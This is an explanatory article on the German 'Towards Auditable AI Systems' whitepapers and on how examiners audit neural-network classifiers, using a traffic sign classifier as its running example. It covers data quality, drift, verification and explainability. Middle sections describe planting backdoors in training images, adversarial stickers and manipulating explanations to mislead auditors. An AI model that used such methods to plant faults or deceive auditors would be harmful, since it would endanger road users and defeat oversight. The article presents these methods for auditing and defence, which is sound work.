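# "Towards Auditable AI Systems": the 2021 and 2022 whitepapers by BSI, the TÜV association and Fraunhofer HHI

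## The two whitepapers and why neural networks are hard to audit

*Towards Auditable AI Systems* is the title of two whitepapers on how examiners can check whether an AI system is secure, safe and robust. Three German organisations published them in May 2021 and May 2022: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of the country's technical inspection companies (then VdTÜV, now TÜV-Verband) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a research institute in Berlin. The papers deal with neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs already help to steer cars, identify travellers at borders and look for skin cancer, where a wrong output can injure someone or let an intruder through.

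*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) went through the technical obstacles one by one and concluded that nobody yet had a generally applicable set of criteria and tools for rigorously showing that an AI system's errors are rare enough. The 2022 whitepaper of the same name (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues) proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table for tracking which aspects of an AI system auditors can already check.

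### The three publishers

BSI, Germany's federal cyber security authority, started work in January 1991. According to BSI, it has had the power since 2009 to set binding security standards for the IT that government agencies buy and use. Under a law of May 2021, it also certifies products at the "high" assurance level of the EU's cybersecurity rules and, separately, supervises compliance with those rules, as BSI's *National Cybersecurity Certification Authority (NCCA)* describes. BSI has had a centre for AI since 2019, which coordinates the development of test criteria, methods and tools. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the centre exists because standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to modern AI systems. The centre's first product was a catalogue of criteria for AI services that run in the cloud.

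The TÜV companies descend from associations that inspected steam boilers, work that TÜV NORD dates back to 1869. They have long experience of assessing machines, and they now charge for inspecting cars, lifts and pressure equipment, among other things. TÜV Rheinland reported revenue of 2.98 billion euros for 2025 in *2025 Annual Results* (2026). Since mid-2025 it has also offered certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The TÜV association has 14 members, whose fees provide most of its income. It spent a little over 1.12 million euros on lobbying in 2025, according to *TÜV-Verband e.V.* (2026), its entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbyists. The Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836* (2026) records that the association's lobbying includes a proposed change to the EU's AI Act,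 on which it takes the standpoint of independent assessment bodies.

This commercial interest matters when the whitepapers call for an agreed framework for AI audits, since the TÜV companies would earn money from one. It matters less for the technical findings, because both whitepapers report that the necessary methods were largely missing or not ready for practical use, which doesn't help the TÜV companies sell certificates.

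Fraunhofer HHI contributes research on explainable AI, methods that show which inputs or internal features led to a model's output. In the institute's announcement of the first whitepaper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), Wojciech Samek, the head of its AI department, credited the institute with having created "the scientific foundation for AI auditing and AI certification". BSI has since been more cautious about explainability methods, warning in 2025 that their limits make their use in official assessments questionable. HHI is also a leading member of a focus group on AI for health, which two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, set up in 2018 to explore standards for testing medical AI.

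### Two workshops and their authors

BSI and the TÜV association had been working on requirements for AI in transport since mid-2019. On 6 October 2020 they and HHI held a one-day workshop, "Auditing AI-Systems: From Basics to Applications", in Berlin and online. The 2021 paper grew out of the workshop's talks and discussions. Of the 22 authors, nine came from TÜV companies or their association, five from BSI and two from HHI. The other six worked at the universities of Cagliari and Bielefeld, ETH Zürich, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, a second Fraunhofer institute (IAIS) and Adelard, a London firm that specialises in the safety of critical systems.

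The second paper summarises ten talks from a workshop on 26 October 2021. Three presented research, including a lane-keeping system from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) whose steering part has only 19 artificial neurons. Four drew on industry experience with automated cars, AI service providers and a skin cancer app, and the last three dealt with standards and regulation. This time the 21 authors included people from Microsoft, Siemens and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. A third of them were TÜV staff. The summaries give each speaker's own opinions, which the other authors did not necessarily share.

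### What an audit is

An audit is a systematic check, with recorded evidence, of whether something meets stated requirements. To audit an electric kettle, an examiner might test whether current can reach the handle and whether the heating element switches off when the water has boiled away, and then compare the readings with set limits. The requirements have to be set before the audit so that the auditor knows which information to collect, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this field.

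Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows that a product meets its legal requirements. ISO and IEC define it more broadly, to cover requirements of any kind, and count testing and certification among its forms. For most products with the European CE mark, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone. A kettle manufacturer, for example, checks its own kettle, declares that it conforms and applies the mark. The law requires an outside tester only for certain products or in special cases.

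Certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met. In Germany, for example, a kettle maker can apply for the voluntary GS ("tested safety") mark. An independent body then examines a prototype and issues a certificate that lasts at most five years, according to *Questions and answers about the GS mark* by BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety and health. The body also monitors production to make sure that the kettles sold still match the prototype.

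This relies on three conditions: somebody has written down what a safe kettle is, people use kettles in a limited number of ways, and one kettle behaves like the next. The first condition did not hold for neural networks in 2021, when Berghoff and colleagues found no generally accepted standards, criteria, methods or tools for auditing AI.

### Why software audits fall short

Auditors know how to examine ordinary software, and in some fields, such as aircraft control, the law requires guarantees that it works properly. "Towards Auditable AI Systems" distinguishes this classical IT from two kinds of AI. Developers can construct symbolic AI, such as a decision tree, directly. Connectionist AI refers to neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, densely connected processing elements. A learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the training data.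 In 2022 Berghoff and colleagues gave three reasons why the usual methods are not enough for connectionist systems.

One reason neural networks are hard to audit is the number of possible inputs. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. That allows 256^3072 different images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but a camera could still take far too many different photographs of a single stop sign to test them all, because the light, angle and dirt vary.

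Neural networks are also hard to audit because their behaviour depends on the training data, so a fault may not be in any line of code. If every training photograph of a certain speed limit sign was taken on a motorway, the network may learn to recognise the motorway instead of the number on the sign. Anyone able to tamper with the data could also introduce faults deliberately.

The remaining reason is that people cannot tell what a network will do by looking at its parameters, the numbers set during training. A network often has more than 100 million of them. A person can in principle follow a decision tree from question to question, although Berghoff and colleagues added in 2021 that a very large tree may be just as opaque in practice.

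Neural networks are hard to audit because they can't be tested on every possible input and an auditor can't read their logic to decide which inputs to test. A web browser can't be tested on every input either, but an auditor who doubts the tests can read the code, find the branches and choose a test for each. A neural network has no such branches, so the auditor must rely on tests of selected inputs and evidence about how the developer built the system. For this reason, "Towards Auditable AI Systems" recommends that auditors examine the system's whole life cycle and not only the finished network.

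### The five phases, with a traffic sign classifier

The 2021 whitepaper divides an AI system's life cycle into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. One example of such a system is a classifier that receives camera images of traffic signs and passes their meaning to a car's driver assistance system. BSI also uses this example and expects recognition to work in bad weather and with damaged or dirty signs and cameras.

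In the planning phase, the developer defines the task: which signs in which countries, at what speeds, in what weather. An auditor would want to see this in writing, with an acceptable error rate for each sign, because missing a stop sign is far worse than reading a limit of 100 as 80. Berghoff and colleagues define risk as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. Both factors depend on the rest of the car, where a digital map with stored speed limits may catch some of the classifier's mistakes. Car makers already do this kind of analysis as part of functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning equipment acceptably low, and the authors place the AI life cycle inside that larger process. After this analysis, the developer can decide not to use AI for the task.

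The auditor then looks at the data, in this case thousands of photographs, each labelled with the correct sign. The questions are fairly mundane: where each batch came from, who labelled it, how many pictures show signs at night or under snow, and who had permission to change the files.

Training is harder to audit. The developer picks a network design, a learning algorithm and the hyperparameters (settings the algorithm does not learn), watches the intermediate results and often starts again. To save money, many developers begin with a network that somebody else has trained. According to the 2021 whitepaper, intuition and experience guide this work rather than a standard procedure. An auditor therefore has no procedure to check the work against and needs good records of the data and code versions, the settings of every run, the reasons for dropping earlier attempts, and the origin of any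 pre-trained network.

The developer evaluates the classifier on pictures it was not trained on. A single accuracy figure gives little information, because if one test picture in two hundred shows a sign under snow, the classifier can misread every snowy sign and still score 99.5 per cent. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of skin cancer detection, where a system may do well on average but much worse on Black patients. The auditor would therefore ask for results by sign and by condition, as well as tests with deliberately altered inputs. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers by putting stickers on the signs.

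In operation, the classifier runs on particular hardware and receives images prepared by other software. The auditor would check that the cars run the version that passed evaluation and prepare images the same way as in the evaluation. Somebody also has to record failures, notice when incoming images no longer resemble the training data, and decide when to retrain.

Developers rarely go through these phases once and in order. They go back to collect more data when the network does poorly on snowy signs, and return to planning when the traffic regulations add a new sign. Retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so improving recognition in snow may worsen it at night, and the earlier test results no longer prove anything about the new version. If a developer keeps adjusting the network after looking at results on the same test pictures, the network gradually becomes fitted to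 those pictures, and the auditor needs new ones.

The GS safety mark on a kettle depends on every unit matching the tested prototype. A classifier that its maker retrains every few months, or that keeps learning in use, has no fixed prototype. The 2021 whitepaper raises the question of when and how often to re-evaluate such a system but does not settle it.

### What the papers leave out

The 2021 whitepaper covers the security, safety and robustness of single neural network modules. For the sign classifier, security concerns an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign, safety concerns the crash that a misread sign may cause, and robustness concerns snow, glare and other conditions missing from the training pictures. In 2022 Berghoff and colleagues added performance, interpretability, traceability (records of data, models and decisions across the life cycle) and risk management. They took this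 list from the requirements in the European Commission's draft AI Act, keeping only those that relate to security and safety and that an examiner can assess objectively.

The 2022 whitepaper sets aside bias, data privacy and human oversight as "user-focused fundamental ethical questions", while stressing that they are very important and that others should cover them. This exclusion matters little for a traffic sign classifier, but in systems that judge people, these questions are hard to separate from safety and performance. In the first paper's skin cancer example, a detector that works worse on dark skin is biased, and it is also unsafe and performs badly for those patients. An auditor who keeps to the 2022 list would find the problem only by splitting the performance figures by skin colour.

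## Training data, changing conditions and models that keep learning

In 2021 Berghoff and colleagues described current models as "in essence pure correlation extractors", which is why a network may learn to recognise the motorway instead of the speed limit sign. They also warned against the common belief among practitioners that poor data may be of little use but cannot do much harm. Developers often gathered data from many sources without enforcing high quality standards.

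### Shortcuts and backdoors

One of the 2021 paper's examples is a network that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-ray images but relied on the word "portable" printed on some of them. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. The label therefore helps to predict the disease, but the correlation is spurious because the label shows nothing about the lungs.

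Suppose half of the test images show pneumonia, and the label appears on 90 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of the rest. A network that used only the label would classify 90 per cent of the images correctly. The test would not reveal the fault, because developers usually take test and training images from the same collection. In a hospital that X-rays everyone with a portable machine, the network would report pneumonia in every patient. Images from a hospital that supplied no training data could expose the problem, and so could explanation methods that highlight the label.

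A backdoor is a false correlation that an attacker plants on purpose. The attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and usually changes their labels too, for example by adding a coloured square to stop signs and labelling them as speed limit signs. The trained network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and gives the attacker's answer only when the square appears, so its accuracy on clean test images stays normal, however many the auditor uses. In subtler attacks the labels remain plausible, so a person checking them finds nothing wrong.

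One defence is to look for outliers. This works poorly on the pictures themselves, so developers train a network on the suspect data and examine its internal activity. A doctored stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign may produce different activity from genuine speed limit signs. In 2021 this method worked only in some cases, and Berghoff and colleagues doubted that any automatic method would be perfect, because it may take human knowledge to tell manipulated pictures from harmless ones. A half-hidden sign is also an outlier, and deleting it makes the classifier worse. Looking for outliers would not help much with the "portable" label either, because that label is common among the pneumonia images.

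The paper also recommends making tampering harder by screening developers and restricting access to the data storage and the development machines. For data and pre-trained networks that come from outside, it suggests cryptographic methods and chains of trust. A supplier can compute a digital fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and sign the fingerprint. Each company that handles the file can then check that it hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. But the signature cannot show that the data were sound to begin with, and a supplier can sign a network that already contains a backdoor.

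Checking the data is even harder in federated learning, where several parties train a shared network without showing each other their data and send only changes to the network's parameters. A talk that Berghoff and colleagues summarised in 2022 presented a method that groups participants by how similar their data appear to be. This can identify some hostile participants, but an auditor who wants to know where the pictures came from would still have to visit every participant.

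### Turning data quality into numbers

The 2021 paper called the quality and quantity of data paramount but did not cover them in depth. BSI later addressed the subject in QUAIDAL, a catalogue for assuring the quality of training data, published as a draft for public comment in the summer of 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), the catalogue divides abstract requirements into building blocks, measures, and metrics and methods, from which a development team can choose. heise online's *Data quality* reports that the catalogue has ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods.

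Representativeness, one of the ten, means that the data reflect the population or conditions the system will encounter. According to heise online, developers should record as many relevant characteristics as possible, weight subgroups deliberately, cover rare combinations, and find and reduce systematic imbalances.

For a traffic sign classifier, the weather and light in each picture are relevant characteristics. Suppose the developer expects 60 per cent of signs to appear in clear daylight, 20 per cent in rain, 18 per cent at night and 2 per cent in snow, while the shares in the training pictures are 62, 20, 18 and 0 per cent. A simple metric is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Here it is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 2, or 2 percentage points, which indicates a close match even though the training pictures include no snow.

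The auditor therefore needs a second metric, such as a minimum number of pictures for each condition. If the developer adds snow pictures until they make up 5 per cent of the set, the network has more to learn from, but snow is then overrepresented in the set. Neither metric would reveal a lack of fog pictures if nobody had recorded fog as a characteristic.

The labels need checking as well. One of the 2022 paper's talks, on automated vehicles, divided the quality of validation data into volume, label accuracy and selection of the right objects. Car makers often use the car's own sensors to help label objects, so a poor camera can also lead to inaccurate labels. Some borderline cases will also stay ambiguous.

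Besides QUAIDAL, a planned European standard on the quality of AI datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The European standards organisation ETSI has published 18 data quality metrics. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests of these metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. This is some evidence that such metrics can find real faults.

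An auditor also needs provenance, the record of where data came from and what people did to them. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) drew on interviews with 16 practitioners in nine organisations. It concluded that data quality depends on keeping evidence throughout the life cycle that the data suit the claims a developer makes for the system. The interviews suggest that a quality score calculated once, when the dataset was new, is not enough, though 16 interviews can't show how common good records are.

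### When the road no longer resembles the test

Most machine learning assumes that training data and future inputs are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that both come from the same mix of situations. "Independent" means that knowing one example does not help predict the next, which is untrue of consecutive video frames. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this assumption fails sooner or later in practice unless the task is very limited.

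The test result then stops predicting the error rate in use. For example, a classifier might read 99.8 per cent of signs correctly in normal weather and 80 per cent in snow. If 1 per cent of the test pictures show snow, its overall accuracy is 99.6 per cent. In an Alpine winter with snow on 30 per cent of the signs, its accuracy falls to 93.9 per cent. The error rate rises about fifteenfold, although the network is unchanged.

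This is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops during operation. In the snow example, only the mix of inputs changes. The correct answers can change too. If a country gives an old sign a new meaning, for instance, the model may give the wrong answer even for a picture identical to one in the training set.

Developers can respond with transfer learning, adapting an existing network to the new conditions with far fewer examples than training from scratch would need. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of an artificial limb whose sensors have moved slightly. But to guarantee the adapted model's accuracy without much new data, developers must make strong assumptions about what can change. Such assumptions are easier to specify for a small sensor movement than for road traffic.

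### Knowing when not to answer

A classifier would be safer when conditions change if it could flag inputs it is likely to get wrong. In the 2022 whitepaper, a talk on camera systems for automated driving split uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, such as a hardware fault. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model and its parameters, which may vary with temperature or age.

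Machine learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by asking whether more data would reduce it. More training pictures can't make a blurred sign legible, but pictures of snowy signs can reduce a network's uncertainty about snow. The talk also classed deliberate attacks as aleatoric, which is odd because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The distinction matters to an auditor because the remedy for aleatoric uncertainty is a better camera, while the remedy for epistemic uncertainty is more data or a different model.

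The 2021 paper describes how a model may reject inputs that lie too far from known data and about which it has low certainty. When the model rejects a picture of a traffic sign, the car uses a fallback, such as its digital map. The following invented figures show the trade-off between misreadings and rejections for 10,000 pictures, of which the classifier would misread 500 without rejection.

| Share of pictures answered | Pictures answered | Errors among them | Accuracy on answered pictures |
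|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 95.0% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 200 | 97.8% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 50 | 99.3% |

Rejecting the first 1,000 pictures avoids 300 errors but loses 700 correct answers. Rejecting another 2,000 avoids only 150 more errors and loses 1,850 more correct answers. A developer can make the accuracy look very good by having the system answer only easy cases, so an auditor should ask for both figures and test the fallback as well.

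Rejecting inputs helps only if the errors have low confidence scores. If the network misreads snowy signs with high confidence, those errors remain. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledged that finding the inputs to reject can itself be a hard problem.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examines how well the confidence of large pre-trained image models matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 90 per cent confidence. Older networks tend to be overconfident, especially under shift, when the data differ from those they were trained on. The newer models were underconfident on familiar data and better calibrated under shift. Standard corrections fixed the underconfidence on familiar data, but they became less reliable as the shift grew more severe and sometimes made calibration worse. An auditor therefore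 can't assume that confidence scores found to be reliable on familiar images will remain reliable when conditions change, for example in snow.

### What a random sample can prove

Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argued that trust in an AI system should rest mainly on correct statistical tests. They criticised the draft AI Act and related standards work for treating real guarantees of function as unrealistic. Doms, of TÜV Austria, also co-wrote both whitepapers and shares the TÜV companies' commercial interest, but readers can check the statistical argument.

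Under the proposal, the developer defines the application domain precisely enough for someone to draw samples from it. The risk of the application determines a minimum performance. The tester then draws independent random samples from the domain and checks whether the system reaches that minimum.

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it reads all n randomly chosen pictures of signs correctly is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. A tester who sees no errors in 2,995 pictures can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million pictures without an error. To make a separate claim about stop signs in snow, the tester needs a separate sample of them.

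Tests in practice often fall short of this. Groß, Jöckel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable AI / ML Testing by Systematic Assessment of Test Data Quality*, point out that the usual comparison of models by their scores only describes the results, without indicating how much confidence they deserve. They argue that testing AI is closer to a statistical test, whose preconditions often do not hold. For example, 3,000 frames from one afternoon's drive are not independent of each other.

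Drift limits what a test can prove, even with a perfect sample. A tester can draw pictures only from roads as they are or have been, so the result holds only as long as the domain stays the same. If snow becomes more common, a tester who has separate results for snow can easily recalculate the overall error rate, as in the Alpine example. But the old sample contains no information about a new kind of sign that appears later.

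Nessler and his co-authors could fairly reply that a precise domain at least makes clear when the guarantee no longer applies, which a vague statement that a system is "robust" does not. The proposal gives an auditor a sound result for a stated domain, and somebody must then keep checking whether the car is still operating within that domain.

### Models that keep learning

Some systems adapt to drift automatically through online learning, updating with each new data point instead of training on a fixed set of examples. This requires determining which old information still matters. A model that changes quickly can learn a new sign within days but may lose its ability to read snowy signs over the summer, while one that changes slowly keeps that ability but continues to misread the new sign. Berghoff and colleagues call this the dilemma between plasticity and stability.

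The 2021 whitepaper reported that simple models could balance the two well. It described ensembles, in which several models contribute to the answer, as particularly suitable, along with methods that can grow more complex as data arrive. Mathematical guarantees again required very strong assumptions. Online learning also lets an attacker poison the model during operation, and new data often arrive without correct labels.

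A certificate for one version of a model may provide little information about the next. For example, the old and new versions could each misread 100 of the same 10,000 test pictures, and so have identical accuracy, even if the update corrected 60 misread parking signs and introduced 60 errors on stop signs. An auditor therefore has to compare the versions sign by sign.

A talk in the 2022 paper recommended keeping the records needed for such a comparison through MLOps, a managed process for developing, releasing and retraining models. But the talk noted that developers still lacked explicit guidance on which results to document and in how much detail.

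### Continuous auditing

ETSI TS 104008 specifies how to assess conformity through continuous auditing, which replaces the single audit with a repeated cycle. The organisation first translates each requirement into something measurable and sets a limit. It then collects measurements and other evidence from the system, largely automatically, and repeatedly compares them with the limits while the system is in use. A provider can use the results for its own assessment, or an outside body can use them for certification.

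For the sign classifier, the requirement might be an error rate of no more than 0.4 per cent, and the check might use 1,000 freshly labelled pictures a month. About four errors would be normal. If eight or more errors triggered an alarm, chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly one month in twenty. If the true error rate doubled to 0.8 per cent, the check would still miss the change in almost half of the months. A larger sample would help, but people have to label it, and for a medical system the correct diagnosis may arrive only weeks later. Software can detect changes in the incoming images without labels, but it cannot detect whether the answers have become wrong.

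Continuous measurement also can't detect problems that don't appear in its data. Monthly samples won't reveal a backdoor until someone uses it, and if the data lacks a category such as fog, repeating the measurement won't add it. The specification can't determine how many misread stop signs are acceptable either.

For a model that learns online, even a monthly check comes after thousands of updates. The developer can instead collect the updates, test them together and release them as a numbered version, but the cars will keep misreading a new sign until the next release.

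## Attacks, proofs, explanations and safety arguments for a trained network

Once a developer has frozen a numbered version, an auditor can examine the trained network, for instance by attacking it with adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Berghoff and colleagues gave three examples in 2021: stickers on traffic signs, malware with unneeded code added to escape detection, and a printed glasses frame that deceives a biometric identification system.

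Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect on a classifier because they can add up across many values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Changing one value by 0.01, or about two and a half of its 256 levels, moves the total by 0.001. If all the values change by this amount in random directions, as with camera noise, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.06. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative weight moves the total by 3.07. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often behave like such a sum when the changes are small.

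Attackers find these directions by optimisation, searching for the smallest change that moves the input across a decision boundary. With full access to the network, they can calculate its gradient, which indicates how the output responds to each input value. Keeping the parameters secret is not enough to prevent attacks, because attackers without full access can send the network many queries or attack a substitute model. An attack developed on a substitute often works on the original network too.

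### Why defences keep failing

In 2021 Berghoff and colleagues found that no defence or combination of defences reliably stopped an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. Gradient masking, for example, makes the gradient useless to an attacker, but the vulnerable inputs still exist, and the attacker can find them using a substitute model. A developer who tests such a defence only with older attacks gets a false sense of security.

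The paper described adversarial training as one of the most promising defences. Developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This can make training much slower, and it protects only against the kinds of attack the developers included.

The position in 2026 is much the same. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how adaptive attacks defeated ten detection methods, then seven of the nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and later all thirteen defences in another evaluation. Adversarial training has held up better, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, gives guarantees, but typically only for changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

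A defence against one kind of attack may also fail against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

Attacks on a real car are harder because a sticker has to work from many distances and angles, and the car can compare the classifier's answer with a map. In one of the talks that Berghoff and colleagues summarised in 2022, the speaker warned that judging robustness by the worst case might be too conservative. That is fair for glare and dirt but not for attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for the worst case.

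For an auditor, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one may only mean that the auditor's attack was too weak.

### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays within limits for every input in a defined set. The 2021 paper focuses on abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of inputs at once.

An example network has two inputs, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the second unit minus the first, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it must stay positive. The table shows the ranges when both inputs vary.

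| Quantity | Inputs vary by up to 0.1 | Inputs vary by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Output | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

With a variation of 0.1, the output can't fall below 0.2, so one short calculation proves the property for infinitely many inputs. With a variation of 0.2, the calculated lower bound is negative and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.2. When x1 is at least as large as x2, the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2. When x1 is smaller, the first unit is zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6.

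The proof fails because the calculation treats the two units as independent. The bound of −0.2 combines the lowest value of the second unit, which requires x1 = 0.3, with the highest value of the first, which requires x1 = 0.7.

A verification tool can fix this by dividing the range. If it cuts the range of x1 into four strips of width 0.1, the lower bound in each strip is 0.1 and the proof succeeds, but it takes four calculations instead of one. For a picture, halving the range of all 3,072 values would produce 2^3072 cases, so tools must choose their cuts carefully and use approximations that fit more tightly than simple intervals, although greater precision takes more computing time.

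### One input is not the whole system

The proof covers only inputs near the starting point. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.3, the same network outputs −0.6.

Berghoff and colleagues called the property proved in this way pointwise robustness and stressed that it does not establish that the system is robust. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers pictures whose pixel values each differ slightly from those in that photograph. A photograph taken a metre closer may differ far more. To show that the system is robust, an auditor would need proofs for all future photographs, which is infeasible for most practical applications.

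The authors also noted that robustness lacked a clear formal definition. Without one, nobody can write down what a tool should prove about, for example, a half-covered sign in heavy snow. *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (Görge, Haedecke and colleagues, 2025) includes a French framework of guidelines and tools for assessing robustness by experiment, but it also states that nobody has yet established a definitive procedure for AI quality assurance.

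### How large a network tools can verify

In 2021, complete guarantees were possible only for small to medium networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report considerable progress in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. The permitted changes to the image ranged from a single pixel to every pixel.

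The same tool solved only 125 of 200 problems on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, although these networks had at most 76,000 parameters. The team that set the problems had removed the easy ones, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify a network.

The competition included 45 problems on networks that recognise German traffic signs. The winning tool found counterexamples for 43 and proved robustness for none. Two of the three networks had classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, so this weakness was not visible from their accuracy. However, the 45 problems used only nine photographs, and some allowed fairly large changes to them.

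Results were much better for a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Three tools solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These networks have 300 neurons and only five inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of flight situations.

An auditor must also be able to trust the verification tool. In one set of 50 problems, the designers hid a counterexample in every network, so any proof had to be wrong. One tool reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another reported 18. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

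### What a heat map can show

When a proof is infeasible, an auditor may at least want to know why the network gave a particular answer. Local explanation methods score how much each input contributed to one output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The 2021 paper sorts these methods into three families.

Perturbation methods change the input and observe the output. Surrogate methods, such as LIME, query the network many times and fit a simpler model to its outputs. Structure-based methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output score back through the layers to the input.

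| Family | Access needed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Inputs and outputs; gradients usually also need the internals | High, except for gradients | Sensitive to the chosen changes, which may create unrealistic inputs |
| Surrogate | Inputs and outputs | High, because of the many queries | Depends on the sampled inputs and on how the simple model is fitted |
| Structure-based | Internal structure | Low | Better scores on a range of criteria, according to Berghoff and colleagues |

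The favourable verdict on structure-based methods needs some caution, because Wojciech Samek, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop LRP.

Explanations can disagree even on the two-input network above. Setting x1 to zero halves the output from 0.6 to 0.3, so x1 seems to matter. But near the starting point the output equals 2·x2, so small changes to x1 have no effect and its gradient score is zero. Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who sees only one could easily misread it.

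Heat maps are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. They helped researchers discover that one network recognised horses by the copyright tags on the photographs. An auditor who notices such a tag on a heat map can remove it and run the picture again. If the answer changes, this second test is better evidence than the map that the network relied on the tag. A map that highlights the horse doesn't show that the network is free of such faults, because it covers only one picture and the method may miss combinations of areas.

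The developer may also benefit from a reassuring map. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. An audit can easily be adversarial. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes how people can mislead an auditor by manipulating explanations through the data or the model. The warning about official assessments comes from BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), which concerns explanations calculated after the fact. The warning is credible, partly because BSI had co-published the more hopeful 2021 paper.

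### Reading the neurons

Another approach is to work out what the parts of a network do. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, describes image networks that represent a rabbit along several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks some layers of a network are already fairly easy to analyse but expects other parts to need different tools.

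An auditor who found the part of a sign classifier that responds to motorways could check whether it affects how the classifier reads speed limit signs. But the rabbit example suggests that searching for a single motorway neuron might miss much of that part, and a list of parts does not show how they combine in one decision.

### Why safety standards do not quite fit

Functional safety deals with how the rest of the car affects the consequences of a wrong answer. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades a hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard can arise, and how easily the people involved can avoid harm. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough.

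If a car's network misses a stop sign at a busy crossing, the hazard might rate ASIL B when an attentive driver can brake, but it could rate ASIL D when the car has no driver. A higher level requires the manufacturer to develop and test the system more rigorously.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, to cars. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2021 that software standards such as IEC 61508 are not fully applicable to AI. Engineers working to these standards trace every safety requirement through the design to particular code and tests, but no lines of code in a neural network correspond to stop signs. A second problem is that the standards deal with malfunctions, and a network may misread a snow-covered sign without any broken chip or programming error.

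ISO 21448 partly closes this gap by covering hazards that come from foreseeable misuse or from the limits of a system that works as designed.

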